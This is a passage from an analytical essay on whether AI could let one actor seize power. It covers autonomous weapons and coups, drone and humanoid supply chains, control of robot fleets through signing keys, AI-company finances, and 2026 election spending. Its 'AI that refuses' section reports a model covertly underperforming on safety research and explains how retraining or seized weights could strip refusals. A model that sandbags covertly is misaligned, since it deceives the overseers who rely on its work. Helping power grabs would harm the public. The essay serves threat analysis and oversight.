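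Singh's theory suggests that machine units could change how coups unfold. Coups are seldom bloody because officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause or fire on colleagues. A machine unit would not hold back for these reasons or wait to see which side is winning. Human officers who knew this might give in sooner, because they would no longer have to guess what the machines would do. But if both sides had such machines, a coup could turn into a battle, which Singh says it usually isn't, and military strength would matter more than beliefs about who will win.

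The argument is sound if the machines can do the whole job, including their own repair and supply, and one person controls them. Otherwise the power to refuse passes to the technicians, or to whoever issues the software updates. A force that still needs 500 maintenance engineers depends on 500 people who can refuse, and they may be harder to replace than riflemen.

### What AI has replaced so far

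In combat, AI has taken over parts of jobs more often than whole jobs. Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, but human pilots have flown the great majority of those drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in the previous year, out of nearly two million. Software steers these drones over the last stretch to the target, where jamming often cuts the pilot's link. Bondar estimated that this raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. AI-enhanced drones almost certainly make up a larger share now.

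In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. No Ukrainian infantry joined the assault, but people controlled the machines remotely. Using machines reduced the number of soldiers in danger much more than the number of people who could have refused to take part.

The United States and China are both trying to build larger autonomous forces. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline, according to news reports. The Pentagon then asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Its policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this standard is vague and a later administration could change it. China showed armed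 robot dogs and uncrewed ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, though a parade is weak evidence of what an army can do without soldiers.

Police forces use AI to search video, match faces and draft reports. Arrests, house searches and crowd control still require officers, and these are the tasks where their refusal has mattered most.

Substitution has gone furthest in surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, uses records of government contracts and local unrest to study facial recognition in China. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and the firms that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both the state and commercial customers. The purchases also reduced later unrest, so AI can reduce the force a government needs by making protest less likely. But China already had a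 large, obedient police force to act on what the cameras found, so the study doesn't show that cameras would do much for a ruler without one.

AI can already do much of the reading, drafting and checking that government officials do, but it has been given much less legal authority. When Albania named an AI system called Diella as its minister for public procurement in September 2025, the prime minister remained responsible for it. AI may still be useful to a leader who wants to bypass officials. If a department once needed 5,000 people to prepare decisions and now needs only 50 to sign them, far fewer people might object or leak.

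### AI that refuses

AI systems in these roles might also refuse orders. In the January 2026 constitution it uses to train its general-access Claude models, Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and withhold its help. If such training works, replacing officials with AI could even make a takeover harder, because every copy of a model would tend to refuse the same order.

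The protection depends on how well the developer controls the model. Anthropic's document doesn't cover models it trains for specialised uses. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies already have access to versions with few safety guardrails, and that senior executives or heads of state could demand the same access. A government that held a model's weights could retrain it. Uniform behaviour is also a weakness, since one successful change to the model would remove the objection from every copy.

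Refusal can also be covert. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. A ruler whose AI staff behaved like this might not find out until an operation had failed. But this is not a reliable safeguard, because the same fault could just as easily weaken the work of people trying to stop a takeover.

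### What an outsider could observe

An actor who was acquiring an obedient enforcement apparatus would leave traces in budgets, appointments and rules. Most have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Why it matters | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One office gains authority to direct large numbers of autonomous weapons without a second approval | Removes the officers who could refuse | Faster response to attack |
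| An armed unit that answers to the leader personally grows quickly | May obey when the army will not | A real threat of assassination |
| Military lawyers, inspectors and senior commanders leave in large numbers, and loyalists or AI systems take over their work | Fewer people can object to an unlawful order | Ordinary reform or budget cuts |
| A government buys more surveillance soon after protests | Lowers the number of police it needs | Rising crime |
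| Foreign troops or contractors guard the capital | Makes up for doubtful loyalty at home | A joint operation against insurgents |

Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy such systems from several suppliers. Legislators and journalists can check whether a government has adopted or dropped rules like these. Analysts can also ask how many people would have to cooperate for an armed unit to leave its base and operate for a week. If that number falls from thousands to a few dozen while the unit's firepower stays the same, the leader has become much less dependent on other people's cooperation, even if every order so far has been lawful. Neither check would reveal a hidden loyalty built into the AI systems.

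## Robots, weapons and the factories that make them

Machines that cannot refuse an order are of little use to a ruler who has only a few. An AI model can design a drone and write its software, but somebody still has to wind the motors, make the battery cells and replace the drone after it crashes. Fighting uses up machines quickly. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that about 4,000 small drones a day were going to Russian troops. At that rate a stock of 100,000 would last 25 days, so an actor in a long conflict needs factories as well as a stockpile.

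### From mine to drone

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter that a pilot steers using video from a camera on its nose. It costs a few hundred dollars and, apart from the explosive, consists of a frame, four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a few chips. The chips are mostly older designs that factories in several countries can make. A drone that steers itself needs a more powerful processor, but one still far cheaper than the chips in a data centre.

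Motors and batteries are harder to get without China. The motors contain strong magnets made with neodymium, one of the rare earths, which are metals that are fairly common in the ground but difficult to separate. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China did about 60% of the world's rare-earth mining, 91% of the refining and 94% of permanent-magnet production. A magnet factory in another country may therefore still depend on metal refined in China. The agency also put China's share of battery production at more than three-quarters.

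In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio over sales to Taiwan, which immediately cut it off from its battery supplier. Skydio owned its designs and software and had a factory in California, but it had to ration customers to one battery per drone and expected no new supplier until the following spring.

Manufacturers can reduce their dependence on Chinese components. In March 2025 the Ukrainian firm Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it said contained no Chinese components. That was a very small share of Ukraine's output, and Ukrainian motor makers have generally still needed Chinese magnets.

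A finished drone also needs charged batteries, a trained pilot or guidance software, and a radio link that the enemy will try to jam. Technicians have to repair the drone and update its radio and software as the jamming changes. Without them, even a fleet of a million drones would soon be outdated.

### From parts to humanoid robot

A humanoid robot has arms and usually legs, so in principle it can use doors, stairs and tools designed for people. It is far harder to make than a drone. Tesla's Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, says the weakest point in the supply chain will determine output. The hands are the hardest part of the hardware because they need custom gears and must withstand long use.

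Early in 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would phase out two car models and use their space at its factory in Fremont, California, to make Optimus robots. Tesla said in October that production had begun. The line is designed to make a million robots a year, but Musk expects it to take at least another year to reach that rate. Tesla has not disclosed how many it makes now. Musk has also delayed customer deliveries until late 2027, citing problems with hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla is preparing a second line in Texas for 10 million robots a year, but planned capacity is poor evidence of how many robots an actor will have.

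Training the robots adds another delay. Tesla's cars collect driving data on the road, but too few of its Optimus robots are in use to supply similar data. The company therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots mainly to practise tasks. A newcomer might also have to build thousands of robots before it had one worth deploying.

Humanoid robots need the same magnets as drones. In April 2025, Musk said China's new export controls on these magnets had affected Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances they would not be used for military purposes. Morgan Stanley estimated that year that the parts for one Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Avoiding Chinese suppliers would add about $85 billion to the cost of a million robots, unless larger orders brought prices down.

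### How much each country makes

China accounted for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing in 2023 and the United States for about 17%, on World Bank figures for value added. China's lead in factory automation is larger. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts industrial robots, which are mostly mechanical arms fixed to a factory floor. These robots cannot patrol a street, but they help make the machines that might. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, gives these figures for new installations:

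| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed 59% of the world's new robots, about nine times as many as the United States. According to Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, it also had the most robots in use at the end of 2024, with 2,027,190, or 43% of the total. Europe had 821,384, the Americas 542,464 and Japan 450,530. The biggest buyers in China are electronics firms and carmakers, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Their skills are close to those needed to make drones and humanoid robots.

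Automating a factory takes more than money. Müller notes that robots need vision systems, other equipment and a production process redesigned around them. The specialist firms that put all this together are often the bottleneck.

Drone figures are much less reliable, because governments at war have reasons to exaggerate or conceal them. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, gave Reuters a comparison of the four main producers in November 2025. Output has probably grown since.

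| Country | Driscoll's estimate, November 2025 | Other official figures |
|---|---|---|
| China | Could probably make more than 8 million a year | None published |
| Ukraine | About 4 million a year | 2.2 million made in 2024 (Ukrainian government) |
| Russia | About 4 million a year | More than 1.5 million in 2024 (Putin) |
| United States | The Army buys about 50,000 a year | At least a million planned over two to three years (US Army) |

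These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the Chinese one is potential output, much of it from factories that now make civilian drones, while the American one covers purchases by a single military service. A disposable quadcopter also counts the same as a large aircraft in both, and the United States is much stronger in large aircraft. But small drones are the type that an actor could most easily acquire in large numbers.

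Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 also vary. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, gives the count by the market research firm IDC, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives one by Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research (2026) made its own estimate. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a much higher figure from a Chinese industry committee.

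| Who counted | Humanoids shipped | By AgiBot | By Unitree | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 | 95% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | About 9,700 | Over 7,000 | Not given |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | About 8,400 | About 5,900 | Over 97% |
| Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000 from China alone | Not given | Not given | 97% |

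The counts all show that Chinese firms make nearly all humanoid robots and that Shanghai-based AgiBot has overtaken its rival Unitree, though they may differ on whether to include half-size or wheeled robots. Growth is very fast. IDC counted only about 18,000 humanoids in all of 2025, according to CGTN (2026).

IDC now expects humanoid shipments to exceed 750,000 in 2030, up from the 510,000 that its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast in April. Even at 750,000 a year, the world's factories would need about nine years to make 6.8 million humanoids, the number of security personnel that Quinlivan's rule implies for a hostile United States. This assumes that each robot could replace one person, that none wore out, and that AI itself does not greatly speed up production.

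### Who owns the capacity

China is the only country with nearly the whole supply chain inside its borders, from rare earths to AI models. Much of it belongs to private companies such as Unitree, which listed on the Shanghai stock exchange this year, but the government can largely direct them. It controls exports, and a 2010 law lets it requisition civilian equipment in a national emergency. Its plan for 2026–2030 also puts robots at the centre of industrial policy, as IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes. These assets therefore give China's leaders much more power than they would give a Chinese company acting against them.

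The American government owns few factories but can require firms to fill its defence orders first. It has also started buying into the supply chain. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed the company a minimum price.

Most AI companies don't own robot factories or the mines and chip plants that supply them, so they have to buy robots or work with a company that makes them. For example, Google DeepMind agreed in January 2026 to develop AI for Boston Dynamics' humanoid robots. Boston Dynamics belongs to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, which plans a factory able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. Google could not use this arrangement to build a robot force without Hyundai's consent.

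A few private groups have both AI models and robots. Amazon develops its own models and had deployed more than a million robots in its warehouses by July 2025. But most of these robots carry shelves or parcels across specially prepared floors and would be useless for guarding a checkpoint.

Among Elon Musk's companies, Tesla has the factories, while SpaceX has rockets, a satellite network and the AI developer xAI, which it acquired in February 2026. According to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), Musk said in October that Tesla and SpaceX had set up special committees on a possible merger, which would need shareholders' support. Even a merged company would rely on outside chipmakers and Chinese magnets, and Tesla's Optimus robot is not a weapon. But the merged company would have fewer outside suppliers to persuade than any other private group with a leading AI model.

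### Who commands a fleet

Someone who has physical possession of a robot may not control it. A well-secured machine accepts new software only with a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Whoever holds that key can change how every machine of that type behaves. If the robot relies on an AI model in a data centre, whoever runs the data centre can stop the robot.

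For decades, governments have let one party hold a weapon while another controls its use. In the 1960s the United States began fitting code locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe. An ally's aircraft could carry one of these bombs, but the ally could not set it off without a code that the Americans held.

Ordinary machines now have similar controls. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked it remotely. In Poland, security researchers reported in 2023 that trains made by Newag contained software that disabled them after repairs at rival workshops. Newag denied installing it.

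Poor key management can let an outsider take control of a ruler's robots. In September 2025, researchers showed that several Unitree models shared the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who knew the keys could take over a nearby robot and use it to infect others.

In October 2025, shortly before Tesla's shareholders voted on his pay, Musk told investors that he did not feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it. He said he was not asking for outright control, and that shareholders should still be able to fire him if he went insane. In November, shareholders approved a package worth up to about $1 trillion, which could raise his stake to around a quarter of the company. One of its targets is the delivery of a million robots.

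He seems to have meant a very large number of robot workers. The remark shows that the head of a robot company expects control of the fleet to matter, but it is not evidence of a plan to use force. Shareholders can vote on who runs Tesla, but whether one executive could send a new instruction to every robot depends on the company's internal rules, such as how many engineers must approve an update.

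Customers can also limit the maker's power. An army can insist on holding its own keys and on machines that work without the maker's network. The maker could then withhold only spare parts and future improvements, which would take longer to hurt the army. A factory that has rented 50 humanoids could switch them off. A company should therefore not count robots it has sold as its own force, even if it can update them.

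### What robots can do in late 2026

Humanoids have begun to do useful work in places arranged to suit them. AgiBot's G2, which has wheels instead of legs, tests tablets at a factory in Nanchang and keeps up with the production line, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), a trade-press report. Another 100 AgiBot robots guide shoppers in ASDA stores. But Koetsier reports that about 69% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 still went to labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. Counterpoint Research puts manufacturing at 13% and warehousing and logistics at 5%.

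Vision is one of the weaker abilities of the AI models that might direct such machines. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when success required getting all 16 tries right, four on each of four similar questions.

Visual perception errors caused 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, and they had particular trouble with things partly hidden behind others. More reasoning hardly helped with vision. When one model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, reasoned less, its reliability fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

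The test used text and still images, so it did not directly measure the abilities of robots, which can move their cameras and measure distance. The 73% is also partly due to the test's design, because more than half of the questions had pictures and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

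Small error rates matter more in long tasks. A robot that judged correctly 97.8% of the time, the best model's single-try score, would make 100 judgements without a mistake only about 11% of the time if its errors were independent. A robot can recover from some errors, such as dropping a parcel, but not from shooting someone because it mistook a phone for a gun.

How much this protects the public depends on what a ruler wants, because machines will probably be able to terrorise a population well before they can police one. A machine needs dexterity and accurate vision to search a flat or arrest one person in a crowd, but not to destroy a building. A ruler who does not care about killing the wrong people can also accept a much higher error rate.

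### What an outsider could observe

Large orders are the easiest sign to interpret. An order for 5,000 humanoids would equal about a fifth of IDC's count for the first half of 2026, so suppliers, competitors and investors would probably notice it. Most large orders will have a commercial purpose, so an analyst should check whether the order fits the buyer's business. A logistics company that buys walking robots needs less explanation than an investment fund that buys them along with thousands of drones.

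Trade records help check companies' announcements. China publishes its magnet exports by destination, and a sharp rise without matching growth in car or wind turbine production would be worth investigating. Records of motor shipments can also help track drone production, since a million quadcopters need four million motors. But the same motors go into hobby and farm drones, and Ukraine's manufacturers have spread assembly over many small workshops. Outsiders are therefore likely to underestimate drone production more than humanoid production.

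Factories and data centres are easier to detect from their power connections than robots are. The Optimus prototype that Tesla showed in 2022 had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery. A million such robots, each using two full charges a day, would draw about 190 megawatts on average, spread over many sites. A single large AI data centre can need five times as much in one place.

Building permits and factory conversions often give the earliest warning. Tesla announced the Fremont conversion in early 2026 and expects full output no earlier than late 2027, which gives outsiders well over a year and a half of notice. That is several times as long as the best closed models' lead over open-weight ones, so rivals would probably have time to catch up in AI as well.

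## Money and what it buys in politics

An actor without robots or soldiers can try to buy them, which makes money the most flexible complementary asset. The leading AI companies have a great deal of it. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Britain spent about as much on its armed forces in 2024, but it spends that sum every year and already has the bases, warships and trained soldiers that earlier budgets paid for.

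### AI companies and governments compared

OpenAI expects about $35 billion in revenue in 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's subscriptions bring in more than $65 billion a year at the rate Cloutier and colleagues gave. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is much richer than either. In February 2026, it said it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year on capital projects, mostly servers and data centres. The military figures below come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks defence budgets.

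| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expected revenue, 2026 | 35 |
| Anthropic's revenue, annual rate | Over 65 |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | 81 |
| British military spending, 2024 | 82 |
| Russian military spending, 2024 (estimate) | 149 |
| Alphabet's planned capital spending, 2026 | 175–185 |
| Chinese military spending, 2024 (estimate) | 314 |
| American military spending, 2024 | 997 |
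| All US federal spending, fiscal year 2025 | About 7,000 |

The largest AI budgets therefore match the defence budgets of major powers, but the US government spends OpenAI's yearly revenue in about two days.

Companies also spend most of this money on the AI itself, and that spending buys no police or soldiers. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He quotes OpenAI researchers who find it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

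### Valuation and cash

Headlines about AI companies usually give their valuation, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. Nobody has that amount to spend. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so it raised roughly 5% of its valuation in cash.

The rest can shrink quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed the day at a value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 2 December the company was worth $1.4 trillion, Dina reports. The drop of about $600 billion from the opening value was more than seven times the cash the company had raised. A founder who tried to sell a large stake at once would push the price down further. One who borrowed against the shares might have to repay the loan early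 if the share price fell.

A valuation also rests on guesses about future income. Before the share sale, private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that this valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the current rate. An AI company that tried to seize power illegally would give customers and investors good reason to doubt such forecasts. Unless they expected the attempt to succeed, the valuation would collapse just when the company wanted to draw on it.

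### Investors, lenders and suppliers as veto holders

OpenAI depends on other people's money more than Anthropic does. It expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year and another $40 billion next year. Its operating loss last quarter was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion, which would cover about six months of next year's shortfall. It cut the target from $30 billion because demand was weak, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. The big rating agencies have not given it a credit rating, so borrowing is expensive. Investors could force OpenAI to cut back within months by declining to put in more.

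Anthropic's new cash would cover its losses for decades at the present rate, but the company has promised much of its future income to suppliers. The *Anthropic IPO Preview* from AllMind, a software firm that uses Anthropic's models, counts more than $180 billion in announced commitments to buy computing. One contract is with a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to the investment firm inter.capital, which cites SpaceX's filing, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX did so, Anthropic could probably find other chips, but perhaps not enough to replace SpaceX's within three months.

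Investors can turn against the whole industry at once. AI shares fell broadly after the American midterm elections of November 2026. Landymore reports that investors were anxious about the industry's spending and feared that the victorious Democrats would regulate it more strictly. American share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

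The Bank of England has warned that borrowing for AI could add to risks in the wider financial system. The largest cloud companies borrow heavily by issuing bonds, and some of the industry's financing is circular. For example, a chipmaker may invest in an AI company that then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If either gets into trouble, the other loses a customer or a source of funds. An AI company that falls out with one lender can normally go to another, but not when all of them are trying to lend less to AI.

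Lenders and investors can veto a bid for power by withholding money, but only slowly. A coup can succeed in a night, and a company with $80 billion in the bank could pay its bills for a long time after investors and lenders stopped funding it. Investors who noticed what the money was for could do much more to stop an actor that needed years to build factories and a private force, because it would have to keep raising money from them. Governments also borrow, but they can compel people to pay taxes, and a government that controls its central bank can pay soldiers with money it creates.

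### How the very rich use politics

Billionaires enter politics surprisingly often. *Billionaire Politicians* (David Krcmaric, Stephen Nelson and Andrew Roberts, 2023) found that more than 11% of the people on Forbes magazine's lists of billionaires had sought or held political office. These billionaires tended to aim for influential posts and usually won their elections.

Billionaires were much more likely to hold or seek office in autocracies than in democracies. Part of the difference probably comes from bodies like China's National People's Congress, where many business owners have had seats. A seat there may protect its holder's fortune, but it gives little say in how the country is governed, because the Communist Party makes the decisions. Even in democracies, billionaires' high success rate in elections doesn't prove that money wins them, because billionaires can avoid races they expect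 to lose.

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters offers a reason why nearly nine in ten stay out. In *Oligarchy* (2011) he argues that the political interest very rich people share is defending their wealth. Where no state protects property, they have to arm themselves or rule directly. In the United States, courts and police protect property, so the rich can leave government to others and pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to keep their taxes down. On this view, most owners of AI companies would rather influence a government than replace it. The theory also implies that an owner who expected the state to confiscate the company would have a much stronger reason to seek control of the state.

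In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that if campaign contributions bought policy, companies would give far more than they do. American defence firms and their employees gave roughly $10 million in the 2000 election cycle, when the government was buying about $134 billion of military goods a year. Ansolabehere and his colleagues also reviewed about 40 studies of how members of Congress voted. In about three-quarters of the estimates, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite effect to the one expected. They concluded that most donors expect no return and give for much the same reasons people join a cause.

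Contributions might buy things that don't show up in votes, such as a meeting with a senator or the quiet removal of a clause. American law has also changed since 2003. Court rulings in 2010 allowed super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. But it is still puzzling that political spending is so small. Crypto and AI groups together spent about $250 million on the 2026 midterms, and OpenAI alone uses up that much cash in about two days.

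### Tycoons who won office and tycoons who lost to the state

Silvio Berlusconi became Italy's prime minister in 1994, months after founding a party. He owned the country's three main private television channels, and staff from his advertising company helped choose and train candidates. The timing mattered as much as the money, because corruption investigations had just destroyed the parties that had governed Italy for decades. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares places that received his channels early with similar places that received them late, and finds that early access raised his party's 1994 vote by about one percentage point. The party won about 21% of the vote, so early access explains only a small part of its support.

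Berlusconi's governments depended on allies and investors he did not control. His first coalition collapsed within a year when an ally withdrew. In November 2011, during his last term, investors demanded such high interest on Italian government debt that he lost his majority and resigned.

Thaksin Shinawatra, a Thai telecoms billionaire, founded a party in 1998 and won 248 of the 500 seats in parliament in 2001. He attracted sitting politicians from other parties and promised cheap health care and debt relief for farmers. The 1997 financial crisis had discredited the previous government and weakened other business families. Thaksin won again by a landslide in 2005, but he never secured control of the army, which removed him in a coup the following year. In 2010 a court confiscated about $1.4 billion of his family's assets.

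Bidzina Ivanishvili's influence in Georgia has lasted longest. He made his fortune in Russia, and when his new party, Georgian Dream, won the 2012 election, he was worth more than a third of Georgia's annual economic output. The same share of US output would be roughly $12 trillion. The incumbent government had stripped him of his citizenship and fined him heavily, but it let the election go ahead and accepted defeat. Ivanishvili was prime minister for only about a year. Many Georgians and foreign governments believe he has directed the country from behind the scenes since then.

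Mikhail Khodorkovsky was richer than any of the three when he challenged Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. He controlled the oil company Yukos, funded several opposition parties and, in February 2003, confronted Putin about official corruption in a televised meeting. In October armed officers arrested him on his plane. The state then demanded billions in back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main oil business, which ended up with the state company Rosneft. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. He could not use television to rally support, because the Kremlin had already taken control of the main national channels from other tycoons.

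Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, was not seeking office when he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to begin, the authorities stopped a share sale that would have raised about $37 billion for his payments company, Ant Group. Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months and gave up control of Ant in 2023.

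The three winners each had a party that could put candidates on the ballot across the country, and each owned or bought into television. Berlusconi and Thaksin also faced rivals whom a crisis had recently weakened, while Georgia was small enough for one fortune to dominate. Most importantly, the people who controlled the police and courts let them compete. Khodorkovsky and Ma lost because those people did not let them, and a few billion dollars more would have made no difference. These five famous cases show that a ruler who controls prosecutors and regulators can take a fortune away within weeks or months, much faster than its owner can turn it into power, but they cannot show how often a tycoon with the winners' advantages succeeds.

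### The 2026 American midterms

In the American midterms of November 2026, crypto and AI groups put wealth to a more modest use: they tried to influence who sits in Congress. White (2026) reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that crypto groups spent $170.5 million across 100 seats. Using the same tracker, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats.

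By 4 November, the day after the vote, twelve of the 16 competitive races had a winner. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve and won two. In the remaining race, AI groups spent against each other. The super PACs put $74.7 million behind the losing side and $28.3 million behind the winning side. These totals seem to include money from earlier primaries, because together they exceed the $92.4 million of general-election money that the tracker's *Election results* page (White) had shown for all 16 races.

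One race accounts for most of the losses. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, out of the Senate, and he won. Without Ohio, more of the money in these races was on the winning side than on the losing side. The dollar totals therefore say little about AI companies, whose biggest bet on a competitive general election was much smaller. Adding up White's figures for the nine lost races gives this split:

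| | Crypto groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending in 2026 | $170.5 million | $79 million |
| Spending on the losing side in the nine lost races | About $69 million | About $7 million |
| Largest bet on a competitive general election | Ohio Senate, over $64 million | South Carolina Senate, $4.8 million |
| Result of that bet | Lost | Lost |

A Republican whom crypto groups had supported lost in Michigan's fourth district, which was still undecided on 4 November. This was the tenth defeat in thirteen races. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), by 13 November Fairshake, the largest crypto network, had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, counting primaries. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing candidates. Fairshake's supporters could still cite a success rate of about 92%, because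 most of the candidates it backed were going to win anyway.

AI groups did most of their spending before the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending by late October went to contested general-election races. More than two-fifths of the primary money concerned one candidate, Alex Bores, who sought the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district.

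Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million in his favour. Bores finished second, so Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted despite spending less, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Other politicians may still have taken Bores's defeat as a warning.

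The industry's money also went to opposing sides in other races. In North Carolina's first district, Leading the Future helped a Republican in her primary, but she lost the general election after a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation spent $612,000 against her. In Colorado's eighth district, the winner had support from donors who want stronger AI rules, so other AI donors would be unlikely to see his victory as their own. AI companies would have to agree on what they wanted before they could act as a private coalition, and in 2026 they spent millions of dollars cancelling out each other's efforts.

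### What the defeats can and cannot show

The win–loss record can't measure what the money did, because super PACs spend most where they expect a close result or fear a defeat. A candidate who loses by two points after $10 million of help might have lost by four without it. The 2026 results also moved together as voters swung towards the Democrats nationally. The Democrats took both chambers of Congress and flipped nine Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Musk regrets nearly $500 million midterm elections spending, says he’s not MAGA* (2026). The crypto groups had put $125.5 million behind Republicans and $45 million behind Democrats, so the national swing alone could have produced much of their poor record.

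Brown's two campaigns illustrate the difficulty. In 2024 crypto groups spent about $40 million against him, he lost, and Fairshake took the credit. Two years later they spent 50% more and he won. The main change was probably the national mood, since Donald Trump had easily carried Ohio in 2024 but was an unpopular president by 2026.

Researchers have tried to estimate the causal effect of campaign spending. Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) compared U.S. House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, which removes differences in their talent and appeal. It found that an extra $100,000 raised a candidate's vote share by only about a third of a percentage point. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), combined 49 field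 experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters. On average, the contact had no effect on whom people voted for in a general election. It worked better in primaries, where voters cannot simply choose by party.

This fits the crypto industry's results in 2026. The industry spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries, including $30.8 million backing winners. In competitive general elections, or on candidates likely to lose them, it spent $69.5 million on efforts that failed and $13.5 million on one that succeeded. An actor who wanted to place friendly people in Congress would therefore probably do better to spend in primaries, starting with districts where one party always wins.

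Elon Musk spent nearly $500 million to help Republicans, more than both industries combined. Much of it went to Texas, where Democrats won every statewide race. Musk said afterwards that he felt "pretty foolish", but that the result might have been much worse without the money. He could easily afford the loss, and he can try again in 2028.

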